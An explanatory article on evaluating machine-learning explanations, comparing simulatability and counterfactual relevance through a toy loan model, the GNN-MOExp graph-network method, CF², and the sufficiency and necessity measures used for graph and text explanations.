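# Simulatability and counterfactual relevance as measures of machine-learning explanations

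## What the two measures ask of an explanation

Simulatability and counterfactual relevance are two measures of the quality of an explanation for a machine-learning model's output. A model is a program that has learned from data to turn an input into an output, for example a loan application into an approval or a refusal. An explanation is information about why the model produced that output, such as highlighted words, a short rule, a small piece of a larger network, or a paragraph of reasons. Simulatability is how well the explanation lets an observer reproduce or predict the model's output. Counterfactual relevance is how much the output changes when someone removes or alters the part that the explanation identifies as the cause.

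Researchers usually cannot check an explanation against the true reasons for a model's output, because nobody knows those reasons. A large neural network computes its output through a very long series of unlabelled arithmetic steps, and people ask for explanations because they cannot see the reasons in the arithmetic. Researchers have therefore often relied on impressions. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observed that evaluation in the field relied largely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

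An explanation can seem convincing without being accurate. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a system in which one model plays a game and a second learns to produce commentary like that of human players. The commentary may sound right and still fail to describe the first model's decisions. Lipton adds that people also give misleading explanations. Journalists and social scientists have found that admissions decisions credited to "leadership" or "originality" often disguise racial or gender discrimination. Researchers use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation seems and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects what the model does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on language-processing models, calls for keeping such criteria separate.

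Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model for triage would have taken that treatment away. A doctor using this model would want to know which patients it will rate as low-risk, which relates to simulatability, and whether asthma is what lowers the score, which relates to counterfactual relevance.

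### One loan model, two explanations

Suppose a model approves a loan when the applicant's income is above 40 and the applicant's debt is below 10, both in thousands. The application form also records whether the applicant rents or owns a home, but the model makes no use of that. Applicant A has an income of 30 and a debt of 5, and rents. The model refuses. Here are two explanations that A might receive:

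- Housing explanation: "You rent, and the model refuses renters."
- Income explanation: "With an income above 40 you would have had the loan."

The table shows the model's output for A and seven other applicants, and what an observer would predict for each if they assumed that each explanation was complete.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Housing | Model | Prediction from housing | Prediction from income |
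| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30 | 5 | rents | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| B | 35 | 12 | rents | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| C | 60 | 20 | rents | refuse | refuse | approve |
| D | 55 | 15 | rents | refuse | refuse | approve |
| E | 70 | 30 | rents | refuse | refuse | approve |
| F | 50 | 11 | owns | refuse | approve | approve |
| G | 45 | 5 | owns | approve | approve | approve |
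| H | 80 | 2 | owns | approve | approve | approve |

For the seven applicants other than A, the housing explanation gives six correct predictions and the income explanation gives three. An observer with no explanation who guessed "refuse" every time would get five right, two more than a reader who relied on the income explanation.

If A owned a home, the model would still refuse the application, so the counterfactual relevance of housing is zero. The model would approve the application if A earned 45. The income explanation therefore identifies the change that would reverse the decision, while the housing explanation predicts the model's decisions well but does not help A get approved.

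The income explanation is true, but it leaves out debt because A's debt was already low enough, and the reader then generalises too far. The housing explanation is wrong about the mechanism and lets the reader predict well only because every renter in this group happens to fail one of the two real conditions. A third explanation, the full rule, would do well on both measures because it lets the reader predict every case and lets A work out that income was the obstacle. The measures therefore need not conflict, but they favour different explanations when the model is too large to state in full and an explanation has to leave something out.

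### The case for simulatability

Lipton used "simulatability" for a property of a whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The loan model is easily simulatable because it takes only two comparisons. Lipton argued that the type of model does not determine whether it is simulatable. A linear model with a great many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also noted that a tree can be enormous while the path to any one prediction stays short, so simulatability might need two versions, one for the size of the model and one for the work of a single prediction. Researchers still use Lipton's definition. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, limits the depth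 of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

Most models that people want explained fail Lipton's test. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tests that apply to the explanation instead. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For example, Applicant C, with an income of 60, might well repay a loan, but the person must predict that the model refuses it. When the model is accurate, this task is difficult for experimenters to use, because a person can score well by knowing the right answers and ignoring the explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person receives an explanation, an input and an output, and must say how to change the input so that the model gives a different, desired output.

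*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which tested several kinds of explanation on people, argues that successfully predicting a model's outputs on new inputs indicates that a person understands why the model produces them. Being able to predict a model is also useful in practice. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that nobody can list every situation in which a complex system may fail, and someone who can predict the model has at least some chance of foreseeing a failure.

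The step from prediction to understanding is the weak part of this argument. The reader of the housing explanation predicts six outputs in seven but is wrong about why the model produces them. Testing the reader on a few renters with high incomes and small debts would expose the error, because the predictions would fail. A simulatability score therefore depends on which inputs the experimenter chose, and a reader can score high on familiar cases while misunderstanding the model.

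### The case for counterfactual relevance

The argument for the second measure comes from philosophy. David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. His example is a car crash with an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Together these causes make the crash at least highly probable, and without any one of them it would not have happened, or would have been much less likely. Each also has further causes. An event's causal history is always too large to recite in full, so an explainer has to choose which parts to mention.

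To qualify for the list, something must make a difference to what happens. Lewis's earlier paper, *Causation* (1973), took up David Hume's phrase for this: if the first thing had not been, the second never had existed. A's income passes this test and A's housing does not. Counterfactual relevance turns the yes-or-no test into an amount by measuring how far the probability of the output moves when the supposed cause changes.

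People's questions also tend to imply a comparison. Lewis asks why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. The answer is that Monash University invited him. He also went because he likes good friends and plenty of trains, but that would equally have been a cause of going to any of the other places, so it does not answer the question. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences. The first of its four findings is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. The others are that people select a few causes out of many, that they find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and that explaining is a social exchange. On this view, A is asking "why a refusal rather than an approval?", and A's low debt is not part of the answer because an approved applicant would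 have had low debt too.

Miller distinguishes the foil from the counterfactual, which writers often conflate. The foil is the outcome that did not happen, here the approval. The counterfactual is the situation in which the cause is absent, here an income that is not 30. A counterfactual explanation, which names a change to the input that would have led to a different output, supplies both, and *Semantics and explanation* (2020) presents it as a form of the everyday contrastive explanation that Miller describes. An experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues, which Miller reports, provides some direct evidence that people think this way. Participants watched two balls collide and judged what would have happened without the collision. Eye-tracking showed that they followed the path the ball would have taken.

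Applicant B is a problem for the measure. B has an income of 35 and a debt of 12, and so fails both conditions. The model still refuses B if only one of them is corrected, so each fact has zero counterfactual relevance, although each is a good reason for the refusal. Lewis denied that causation always requires this kind of dependence, since an effect might have come about in some other way without the cause, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* reports that later discussion has cast doubt on any simple analysis of this type. One repair, which Miller takes from Chockler and Halpern, is to grade responsibility. If N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on a given cause, that cause has responsibility 1/(N+1). A's income scores 1 because nothing else has to change first. B's income scores 1/2 because the debt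 has to be corrected first, and B's debt scores 1/2 because the income has to be corrected first.

A large effect on the outcome is not enough to make a factor a good explanation either. Miller uses Hilton and Slugoski's example of the space shuttle Challenger explosion. "Because of faulty seals" is a good explanation, while "because there was oxygen in the atmosphere" is a bad one, even though the explosion could not have happened without oxygen. People prefer explanations that cite abnormal conditions, and oxygen is present at every launch. A measure based only on removing factors and observing the output cannot capture which conditions are normal.

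In *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) read Lewis's sentence about causal history in two ways. An explanation can give the chain of steps from input to output, which a person can run forward, or it can give the fact without which the output would have been different. The first reading leads them to simulatability and the second to counterfactual relevance. Lewis himself valued prediction less than this suggests. When other philosophers proposed that a good explanation should show that the event was to be expected, he replied that it should do so only if the event really was to be expected, and he did not count expectability as a merit of its own.

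### Changed outputs and predicted changes

Counterfactual relevance and counterfactual simulatability are easy to confuse. To find a factor's counterfactual relevance, a researcher edits the input, runs the model and measures how far the output moves, without anyone having to predict the result. Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation helps a person who has read it predict what the model will do with the edited input.

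The loan model shows that either measure can be high while the other is low. The income explanation names a factor with high relevance for A, but a reader who is asked what the model would do if A earned 45 and owed 25 will wrongly answer "approve". If A were instead told "Housing made no difference to the decision", the named factor would have no relevance, but the reader would correctly predict the result of every edit to A's housing.

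Changes to the task have added to the confusion. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the person had to find a change that would produce a different output, which is close to asking for a factor with high relevance. *Evaluating Explainable AI* had the experimenters supply the edited input and the person predict the output, because this scales better than collecting creative answers. In this version, an edit that leaves the output unchanged is as good a test item as one that changes it. Both versions are still in use. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) describes the older one, while *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the newer one in two phases. A predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, and guesses the model's new answer. It then guesses again with the explanation added, and any improvement counts in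 the explanation's favour.

Testing on changed inputs is useful because an explanation may give away the output it explains. "You earn too little for a loan" tells the reader that the answer was no, so predicting a refusal from it is trivial. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) raise this problem in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* and have the reader predict the model's answers on other inputs. If a language model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, the reader will expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too, and the test checks whether it does.

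### Scores, success and ratings

A paper that reports a result about simulatability may have measured any of three quantities. A program can compute a score by applying an explanation to the eight loan applicants and counting the matches with the model. The researcher can show the explanation to people and count how many of the model's outputs they predict correctly. Or the researcher can ask people to rate, from one to five, how well the explanation reproduces the model's decision. Researchers can measure counterfactual relevance in the same three ways, by computing the change in the output, counting how often people find a change that reverses the output, or asking people to rate how much the named factor mattered.

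A score computed from the model can differ widely from how well people predict the model's outputs. Chen and colleagues give the extreme case of using a model's raw weights as the explanation. A computer can reproduce every output from them, so the computed score would be perfect, but a human reader could predict almost nothing. Chen and colleagues reserve the term "simulatability" for prediction by humans, while Liu and colleagues compute it from the model. People's ratings of an explanation can also differ from their success at prediction. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) warn against confusing what people think they know with what they know, and note that it may be possible to manipulate trust independently of how accurate the predictions are.

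Doshi-Velez and Kim's classification only partly guards against this. They distinguish evaluation without people, which relies on a computed proxy, from evaluation where people do simplified tasks and evaluation where people such as doctors do their real work. But the middle category includes both forward simulation and a forced choice, where people see two explanations and pick the one that seems better. Forward simulation has right and wrong answers, while the forced choice records a preference, which can go to the wrong explanation. Lewis held that telling someone the CIA was behind an event when it was not has no merit at all, even if that is what he hopes to hear.

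Liu and colleagues asked what explanations people will accept, and ratings are still the natural evidence for that question. The explanations were of a graph neural network, a model that uses the links between items to make predictions about them. The researchers computed both measures from the network and collected five-point ratings from participants, who did not have to predict any outputs. They set out to test the conjecture, called the screening conjecture from here on, that people first work through an explanation in their heads, quickly and with little effort (what psychologists call System 1 thinking), and judge whether it reproduces the output. On this conjecture, people use slower, effortful System 2 reasoning to consider what would have happened without the supposed cause only if the explanation passes the first check.

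## Defining and trading off the two measures on a graph neural network

To test this conjecture, Liu and colleagues needed explanations that scored high on one measure and low on the other, so they had to turn both measures into formulas. They worked with graphs, which consist of items (nodes) and links between them (edges). In Cora, a standard test dataset, the nodes are 2,708 research papers, the edges are citations, and the model assigns each paper to one of seven research areas.

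A graph neural network classifies a paper partly from the papers connected to it by citations. It starts with a list of numbers for each paper, which on Cora records the words the paper contains. In each layer, every paper receives a message from each of its neighbours. In the simplest case, the message is the neighbour's current list. The network combines the messages, for example by averaging them, and applies weights learned in training to produce a new list for the paper. After one layer the list reflects the paper's direct neighbours, and after two it also reflects their neighbours. The network then converts the final list into a probability for each research area. Liu and colleagues explained a two-layer network, so a paper more than two citations away from the target could not affect the target's classification.

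### The two formulas

An explanation here is a small connected piece of the graph that includes the target paper. Call it G. Simulatability combines a limit on the size of G with a score for how well G reproduces the network's output. G may contain at most C nodes, and Liu and colleagues set C to four in their main experiments. They also ban cycles, because a cycle lets an explanation support itself: Alice is a database researcher because she cited Bob, who is a database researcher because he cited Alice. The score is

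ν(G) = −[KL(y‖y′) + KL(y′‖y)]

where y is the list of class probabilities for the target when the network runs on the full graph, and y′ is the list when it runs on G alone. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(k) ln(p(k)/q(k)), summed over the classes k. It is zero when the lists are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q changes its value, so the formula adds both directions. The minus sign makes higher scores better. A perfect explanation scores 0, and there is no lower limit.

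For counterfactual relevance, the researcher removes part of G. Call the removed part Δ and the remainder G̃, which must still contain the target. Then

μ(G, G̃) = (ν(G) − ν(G̃)) / |Δ|

where |Δ| is the size of the removed part, and counterfactual relevance is the absolute value |μ|. If G̃ stays connected, each removed node takes exactly one edge with it, so counting nodes and counting edges give the same |Δ|. Dividing by |Δ| favours a small removal over a larger one with the same effect. Liu and colleagues say that this prohibits the extreme case of removing everything except the target, but division only lowers the score of such a removal.

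Here are the numbers for a network with two classes:

| Input to the network | Class probabilities | Divergence from y | Divergence to y | ν |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full graph | (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation G | (0.85, 0.15) | 0.0109 | 0.0122 | −0.023 |
| Reduced subgraph G̃ | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.5507 | 0.7507 | −1.301 |

The explanation closely reproduces the original output, and the reduced subgraph reverses the predicted class. If the removed part was one node, μ is −0.023 + 1.301, or about 1.28. If it was two, μ is about 0.64.

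### How the formulas are coupled

The two scores are linked because μ is calculated from ν. When a removal worsens the match with the full graph, any improvement in ν(G) also raises μ. In the example, a perfect explanation with the same reduced subgraph would raise μ from 1.28 to 1.30.

The absolute value reverses this relationship when a removal improves the match. Suppose G gives (0.6, 0.4) and removing one node gives (0.88, 0.12), almost the original output. Then ν is about −0.538 before the removal and −0.004 after it, so μ is about −0.53 and the counterfactual relevance is 0.53. For such removals |μ| cannot exceed |ν(G)|/|Δ|, so an explanation has to reproduce the output badly to score well on relevance. Liu and colleagues describe a removed part with a high |μ| as the likely cause of the output on G. That description is fair here, since the node pulled the probability down from 0.88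 to 0.6. But someone who wanted to know why the network gave the first class 0.9 on the full graph would be shown a node that counted against that class.

The formula also measures a change in distance from the original output, which can differ from the change in the output itself. If the full graph gives (0.5, 0.5), the explanation (0.7, 0.3) and the reduced subgraph (0.3, 0.7), the removal reverses the predicted class. But the outputs of both subgraphs are equally far from the original output, so μ is zero.

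### Reading a removed part as a cause

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the removed part as "the" cause of a prediction. Suppose G is a chain in which node 2 links to node 1 and node 1 links to the target. Node 1 combines messages from node 2 and the target, then passes the result to the target. The target's own features therefore influence both node 1's message and the final output. Liu and colleagues call these features a confounder, meaning something that affects both a supposed cause and its outcome, and say that the effect of removing node 2 should be adjusted for them.

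I would put the warning slightly differently.

 

The researcher removes node 2 and reruns the network, so the size of the change in the output is known exactly, without the adjustment for confounders that statisticians make when they infer an effect from observational data. But it is unclear how much of that change to credit to node 2. If node 1 averages its two messages, removing node 2 also doubles the weight of the target's own features in that average, which may cause part of the change.

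The effect of a removal also depends on what else is in the subgraph. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, deals with this by averaging a player's contribution over all the groups that the player could join. Liu and colleagues connect it to their measure by averaging over 𝒮(Δ), the set of all subgraphs that contain Δ:

SV(Δ) = (1/|𝒮(Δ)|) Σ μ(G, G − Δ)

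The average keeps the signs of the contributions, so a part with a μ of 0.5 in one subgraph and −0.5 in another has an average of zero, although its counterfactual relevance is 0.5 in both.

This formula weights every subgraph equally, so strictly it gives a relative of the Shapley value, not the Shapley value itself. *Interpreting Graph Inference with Skyline Explanations* (Qiu, Che and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard weights, which depend on the size of the group that a part joins. With three parts, a part's contribution on its own gets a weight of 1/3, its contribution alongside either one other part gets 1/6, and its contribution alongside both gets 1/3. A plain average gives each of these four cases a weight of 1/4.

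### The search

The algorithm, GNN-MOExp, starts with the target alone and adds one adjoining edge at a time, going as deep as it can before it backs up and tries a different edge. It skips any edge that would take the subgraph past four nodes, close a cycle or go more than two steps from the target. A fixed numbering of the edges prevents it from building the same subgraph twice. It runs the network on every subgraph and stores the resulting ν. This requires only the network's outputs, so the method also works when the weights are private.

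For the reduced subgraphs, the program reuses the smaller subgraphs from which it grew each explanation. This saves computation but may miss some removals. Suppose the target has two neighbours, a and b. The search starts with the target alone, adds a, and then adds b to form a three-node explanation. It then sets aside the edge to a and builds a separate subgraph from the target and b. If the program follows the published description literally, it doesn't use this separate subgraph to test the three-node explanation. It tests removing b and removing both neighbours, but never removing a by itself, even if a is the citation that matters most.

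The number of subgraphs can grow exponentially with the number of nodes in the neighbourhood, but the search averaged no more than three seconds per target on Cora and on Citeseer, another citation network.

Each candidate is now a pair made up of an explanation and a reduced version of it, with a score on each measure. One candidate Pareto dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. A candidate is Pareto optimal if no other candidate dominates it. Many candidates are usually Pareto optimal, including some that score very well on one measure and very badly on the other, so the algorithm needs another rule to choose among them.

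Liu and colleagues rank the candidates once by simulatability and once by counterfactual relevance, add each candidate's two ranks, and select the candidate with the lowest total. They decided against a weighted sum of the scores because the right weight is hard to specify and the ranges of the two scores vary from one target to the next. Their experiment with people also suggested that a gain on one measure does not make up for a low score on the other.

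This rule still trades one measure against the other, since a gain of one place on one measure offsets a loss of one place on the other. A rule based on the screening conjecture would instead discard every candidate below some minimum simulatability and then take the one with the highest counterfactual relevance.

### Does the rule always pick a Pareto optimal candidate?

Liu and colleagues give a short proof that no other candidate dominates the selected one. A dominating candidate would rank higher on at least one measure and at least equal on the other, so the sum of its ranks would be lower and the algorithm would have selected it instead.

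The proof works only if tied candidates share a rank. Ties are routine because every explanation appears in several candidates, one for each reduced version, all with the same simulatability score ν. Suppose one explanation has three reduced versions, A, B and C, with counterfactual relevance 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A dominates the others. If the program ranks the tied simulatability scores 1, 2, 3 in the arbitrary order B, C, A, the rank totals are 4 for A, 3 for B and 5 for C, and the algorithm would select B instead of A.

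*Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (Corne and Knowles, 2007) describes the same sum-of-ranks method under the name Average Ranking. Its definition of rank fixes this problem: a candidate's rank is one plus the number of candidates strictly better than it. A, B and C then all rank first on simulatability, and A wins. The proof now holds in general. If A dominates B, every candidate strictly better than A on a measure is also strictly better than B on that measure, so A's rank is never worse than B's. On the measure where A beats B, A itself adds one to B's rank, so A's total is lower. The guarantee covers only the candidates that the search has generated.

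Even when ranks are shared, the algorithm has another weakness, because poor candidates can change the result. In the next table, the algorithm chooses first among P, Q and R, and then among all five candidates once S and T are added.

| Candidate | Simulatability | Counterfactual relevance | Total among P, Q, R | Total among all five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | −0.02 | 0.50 | 3 | 5 |
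| Q | −0.10 | 0.90 | 4 | 4 |
| R | −0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 7 |
| S | −0.30 | 0.80 | | 6 |
| T | −0.40 | 0.70 | | 8 |

Q beats both S and T on both measures, so neither of the added candidates should be selected. But adding them lowers P's relevance rank, which moves the choice from P to Q. Widening the search could therefore change which of two explanations the algorithm ranks higher, even though neither explanation has changed. Corne and Knowles note that some ranking methods depend on the other candidates in this way, while adding up the raw scores always puts two candidates in the same order regardless of the others. Simple variants of Average Ranking usually did best in their tests, but those tests used the method to guide a search with 5 to 20 objectives, rather than to choose one explanation on two.

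### The 2021 comparison

Liu and colleagues compared GNN-MOExp with eight alternatives on nine datasets: three citation networks, two social networks, two networks of Amazon products that customers bought together, and two co-authorship networks. Most of the alternatives assign a weight to each edge, and the researchers built an explanation by adding the highest-weighted adjoining edges until it had C nodes. The gradient method, for example, favours the edges to which the output is most sensitive. These are the average scores on Cora for four of the methods:

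| Method | Simulatability | Counterfactual relevance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | −0.530 | 0.330 |
| Shapley | −0.256 | 0.615 |
| Random edge weights | −0.196 | 0.240 |
| GNN-MOExp | −0.049 | 0.467 |

Suppose a two-class network gives a class a probability of 0.9 on the full graph. If it gave that class 0.82 on an explanation, the explanation would score about as well as GNN-MOExp did. At 0.6, it would score about as badly as the gradient method.

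GNN-MOExp had the best average simulatability on all nine datasets, and the lead was statistically significant on eight. It never had the best counterfactual relevance. The Shapley method led on that measure on the three citation networks, the gradient method on three other datasets, and a variant of GNN-MOExp on the remaining three. That variant picks the candidate whose two ranks are most evenly balanced, even if it is mediocre on both. Liu and colleagues write that their algorithm dominates the single-objective methods on both measures across the nine datasets. By their own definition of dominance, the claim holds for established methods such as GNNExplainer, which looks for a subgraph that preserves the prediction, but not for the Shapley method on Cora.

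The comparison favours GNN-MOExp because its search optimises the same two formulas used to score the explanations. On Cora, even random edge weights produced better simulatability than GNNExplainer (−0.196 against −0.213), which suggests that building four-node explanations from edge weights put some of the alternatives at a disadvantage. The coupling between the formulas may also have affected the results. On three datasets, the gradient method had the worst simulatability and the best counterfactual relevance, which would happen if many of its removals moved the output back towards the original. The published averages combine both directions, so they do not show whether this happened.

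Liu and colleagues also checked whether the explanations stay the same under irrelevant changes to the network or its input. They added an edge to the target, or randomised the weights in the last layer, and compared the explanations before and after. The explanations changed more when the predicted class changed, as they should. When an added edge left the class unchanged, fewer than two edges of the explanation changed on average, though a four-node explanation without cycles has only three edges.

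### What later work did with the two objectives

Qiu and colleagues kept the idea of Pareto optimality but returned several explanations instead of one. They argue that a single explanation can be one-sided. In their example, a network flags a Bitcoin address as illicit, and different subgraphs match different money-laundering patterns, so an investigator benefits from seeing more than one. Their method optimises three measures: how well the explanation alone preserves the output, how much the output changes when it is removed, and how small it is. The user sets the maximum number of explanations.

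They report that GNN-MOExp returned about 200 subgraphs in their tests, although the 2021 selection rule is meant to pick one. On Cora, their method's combined score was 1.79 times that of GNN-MOExp. This score averages over everything a method returns, so a long list of subgraphs of uneven quality may have lowered GNN-MOExp's result. It is also an equally weighted sum of the three measures, and Qiu and colleagues criticise using this kind of summary to choose explanations.

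Liu and colleagues removed part of the explanation, whereas several later papers remove the whole explanation from the graph and use the terms sufficiency and necessity. *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* (2024) balances the two measures with a combined score, and *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) takes their harmonic mean, which is low if either measure is low. *xAI-Drop* (2024) instead plots the two against each other on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed and judges explanations by the trade-off.

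The two objectives do not both suit every problem. *PowerGraph* (2024), a set of test problems about power-grid failures, omits the test of running the model on the explanation alone because the failed lines by themselves do not form a power grid. *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2024), on graphs whose edges can join more than two nodes, questions whether a large change in the model's output after removing an explanation shows that the explanation is concise and necessary, and measures the explanation's size separately.

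Work on counterfactual explanations has continued partly as a separate line. *ATEX-CF* (2026) still divides explanation methods into factual and counterfactual ones, and describes recent methods that can add edges as well as delete them. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) looks for the smallest change to the graph, including its nodes' features, that alters the prediction. GNN-MOExp can only delete, so it cannot show that a paper would have been classified under a different research area if it had cited one more source.

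## Sufficient parts and necessary parts in graph and text explanations

Many researchers who work on graphs and texts ask the same two questions as Liu and colleagues under different names. They call an explanation sufficient if the model keeps its output when it receives only the explanation. They call it necessary if deleting only the explanation changes the output. Sufficiency corresponds to simulatability computed from the model, and necessity corresponds to counterfactual relevance.

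### Either input or both

Take a model with two inputs, a and b. Both are present, and the model outputs "yes".

Suppose a model outputs "yes" whenever it has either input a or input b. Each input is sufficient, but neither is necessary, because the model still outputs "yes" if a researcher deletes one and leaves the other. Someone who deleted one input at a time would conclude that neither matters.

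Now suppose the model outputs "yes" only when both inputs are present. Deleting a changes the output to "no", so a is necessary. But the model outputs "no" when given a alone, so a is not sufficient.

| Explanation | Either input is enough | The model needs both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | sufficient, not necessary | necessary, not sufficient |
| b | sufficient, not necessary | necessary, not sufficient |
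| a and b | sufficient and necessary | sufficient and necessary |

The loan model has both patterns. Either of Applicant B's two faults was enough for a refusal, while Applicant G needed both high income and low debt to get a loan.

Deleting the explanation leaves only the rest of the input, so the explanation is necessary exactly when the rest is not sufficient to produce the output. The sufficiency and necessity tests agree when only one of the two parts can produce the output by itself. The explanation passes both tests if it is that part and fails both if it is not. The tests conflict when both parts can produce the output alone, which makes the explanation sufficient but not necessary, or when neither can, which makes it necessary but not sufficient.

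In both models, the pair of inputs passes both tests but no single input does, so the conflict comes from wanting a short explanation. *GraphFramEx* (2022), a framework for evaluating explanations of graph neural networks, notes that one prediction can have several sufficient explanations. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* contrasts the smallest subgraph that determines the class with an explanation that covers every possible cause, and proves that on some tasks the smallest subgraph has a faithfulness of zero. The either-input model shows how this can happen, because input a has no necessity and a harmonic mean is zero if one of its terms is zero.

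Liu and colleagues' version of the deletion test gives a different result here because it removes a part from the explanation rather than from the full graph. If the explanation consists of the target and a, removing a leaves only the target, so the output changes and a scores high on counterfactual relevance. Deleting a from the full graph would have left b in place and the output unchanged. Their measure therefore can't detect a backup cause that lies outside the explanation.

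### CF²: searching for both at once

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022) introduces CF² (for "counterfactual and factual"), a method for finding explanations that are both sufficient and necessary. Its main example is a network that predicts whether a molecule causes genetic mutations, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The true cause is nitrobenzene, a ring of carbon atoms with a nitro group attached. A method that looks only for a sufficient part may return the nitrobenzene plus edges from other carbon rings, since the extra edges don't make the explanation any less sufficient. At the extreme, it could return the whole molecule. A method that looks only for a necessary part may return just three edges, because removing them is enough to break the nitrobenzene, even though they are too few to identify it.

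CF² describes an explanation by two masks, M for edges and F for node features, in which 1 means "part of the explanation" and 0 means "not part of it". A is the table of edges, X is the table of features, ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry, and ŷ is the class that the network predicts on the full graph. The explanation has to satisfy two conditions:

- Factual: argmax P(c | A⊙M, X⊙F) = ŷ
- Counterfactual: argmax P(c | A − A⊙M, X − X⊙F) ≠ ŷ

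Here argmax returns the class c with the highest probability. The network runs on the explanation alone in the factual condition and on the remainder in the counterfactual condition.

Ideally, CF² would find the smallest masks that meet both conditions. Masks of zeros and ones are hard to optimise, because the usual training methods work by making small adjustments. CF² therefore lets the mask entries take intermediate values and minimises

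‖M‖₁ + ‖F‖₁ + λ[αL_f + (1 − α)L_c]

The first two terms add up the mask entries, so they penalise large explanations. L_f penalises failing the factual condition and falls to zero once ŷ leads its strongest competitor by at least 0.5 on the explanation alone. L_c falls to zero once the competitor leads ŷ by at least 0.5 on the remainder. Suppose ŷ has a probability of 0.9 against the competitor's 0.1 on the explanation, and 0.45 against 0.55 on the remainder. Then L_f is 0, but L_c is 0.5 + 0.45 − 0.55 = 0.4. The prediction has already flipped, but reducing L_c further would widen the competitor's lead. After the optimisation, CF² keeps the edges and features whose mask entries exceed 0.5.

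The weight α sets the balance between the two conditions. Liu and colleagues had avoided such weights, but Tan and colleagues used 0.6 and found that the choice of value made little difference. On the two datasets where they varied α, every value between 0 and 1 worked better than using one condition alone.

They evaluate explanations by the probability of sufficiency (PS), which is the percentage of explanations that preserve the predicted class on their own, and the probability of necessity (PN), which is the percentage whose removal changes it. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, F_NS = 2·PN·PS/(PN + PS). The following results are for the molecules, where the researchers could also compare each explanation with the known cause, nitrobenzene. Precision is the share of the explanation that belongs to the known cause, and recall is the share of the known cause that the explanation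 includes. CF-GNNExplainer extends GNNExplainer to look for necessary parts instead of sufficient ones.

| Method | PN | PS | F_NS | Precision | Recall | Average edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GNNExplainer | 71.8% | 97.4% | 82.7% | 59.7% | 85.2% | 15.0 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 96.3% | 7.5% | 13.9% | 66.1% | 39.5% | 7.7 |
| CF² | 97.4% | 100% | 98.7% | 65.3% | 88.6% | 15.0 |

CF-GNNExplainer nearly always changed the prediction by deleting a few edges, but those edges alone almost never produced the original prediction. A model that needs several inputs together would show this pattern.

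The near-perfect result for CF² comes from a filtered dataset. Of the 2,401 mutagenic molecules in the original data, 1,953 contain no nitrobenzene. Tan and colleagues removed these and 83 harmless molecules that contain it, so that one structure fully determined the class. When a class has a single cause, the same part is most likely to be both sufficient and necessary. On NCI1, a set of chemical compounds without this filter, CF² had a PN of 100% but a PS of 63.8%.

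The necessity test can also be too easy. On Tree-Cycles, an artificial dataset where the pattern to find is a cycle of six edges, all four methods compared had a PN of 100%, while PS ranged from 29.9% to 81.9%. Removing one edge breaks a cycle, which is probably why even poor explanations passed.

CF² had the best F_NS in all six comparisons, but its search optimised for the same two conditions that F_NS measures. One of its leads is also smaller than the published scores suggest. For explanations made of node features on CiteSeer, the published F_NS for GNNExplainer is 72.8%, but calculating it from the method's PN and PS gives 83.3%, against 83.6% for CF². The three datasets with known causes allow a more independent check. On these, F_NS ranked the methods in the same order as the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. This is encouraging, but each ranking contained only four methods.

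### The same tests on text

The version for text is older. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. They proposed two measures of whether a model relies on the words that an explanation highlights. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full text x, and let r be the highlighted words:

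- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Suppose a model is 90% confident that a film review is positive. Without the words that the explanation highlights, its confidence falls to 30%, so comprehensiveness is 0.6. With only those words, its confidence is 80%, so sufficiency is 0.1. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, which is confusing because a low sufficiency score means that the words are sufficient.

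The name "comprehensiveness" is also slightly misleading. DeYoung and colleagues intended the measure to test whether an explanation includes every feature that the prediction needs. It does this when either input is enough for the prediction, because an explanation that leaves out b scores zero. But when the prediction needs both inputs, an explanation that contains only a gets a perfect score.

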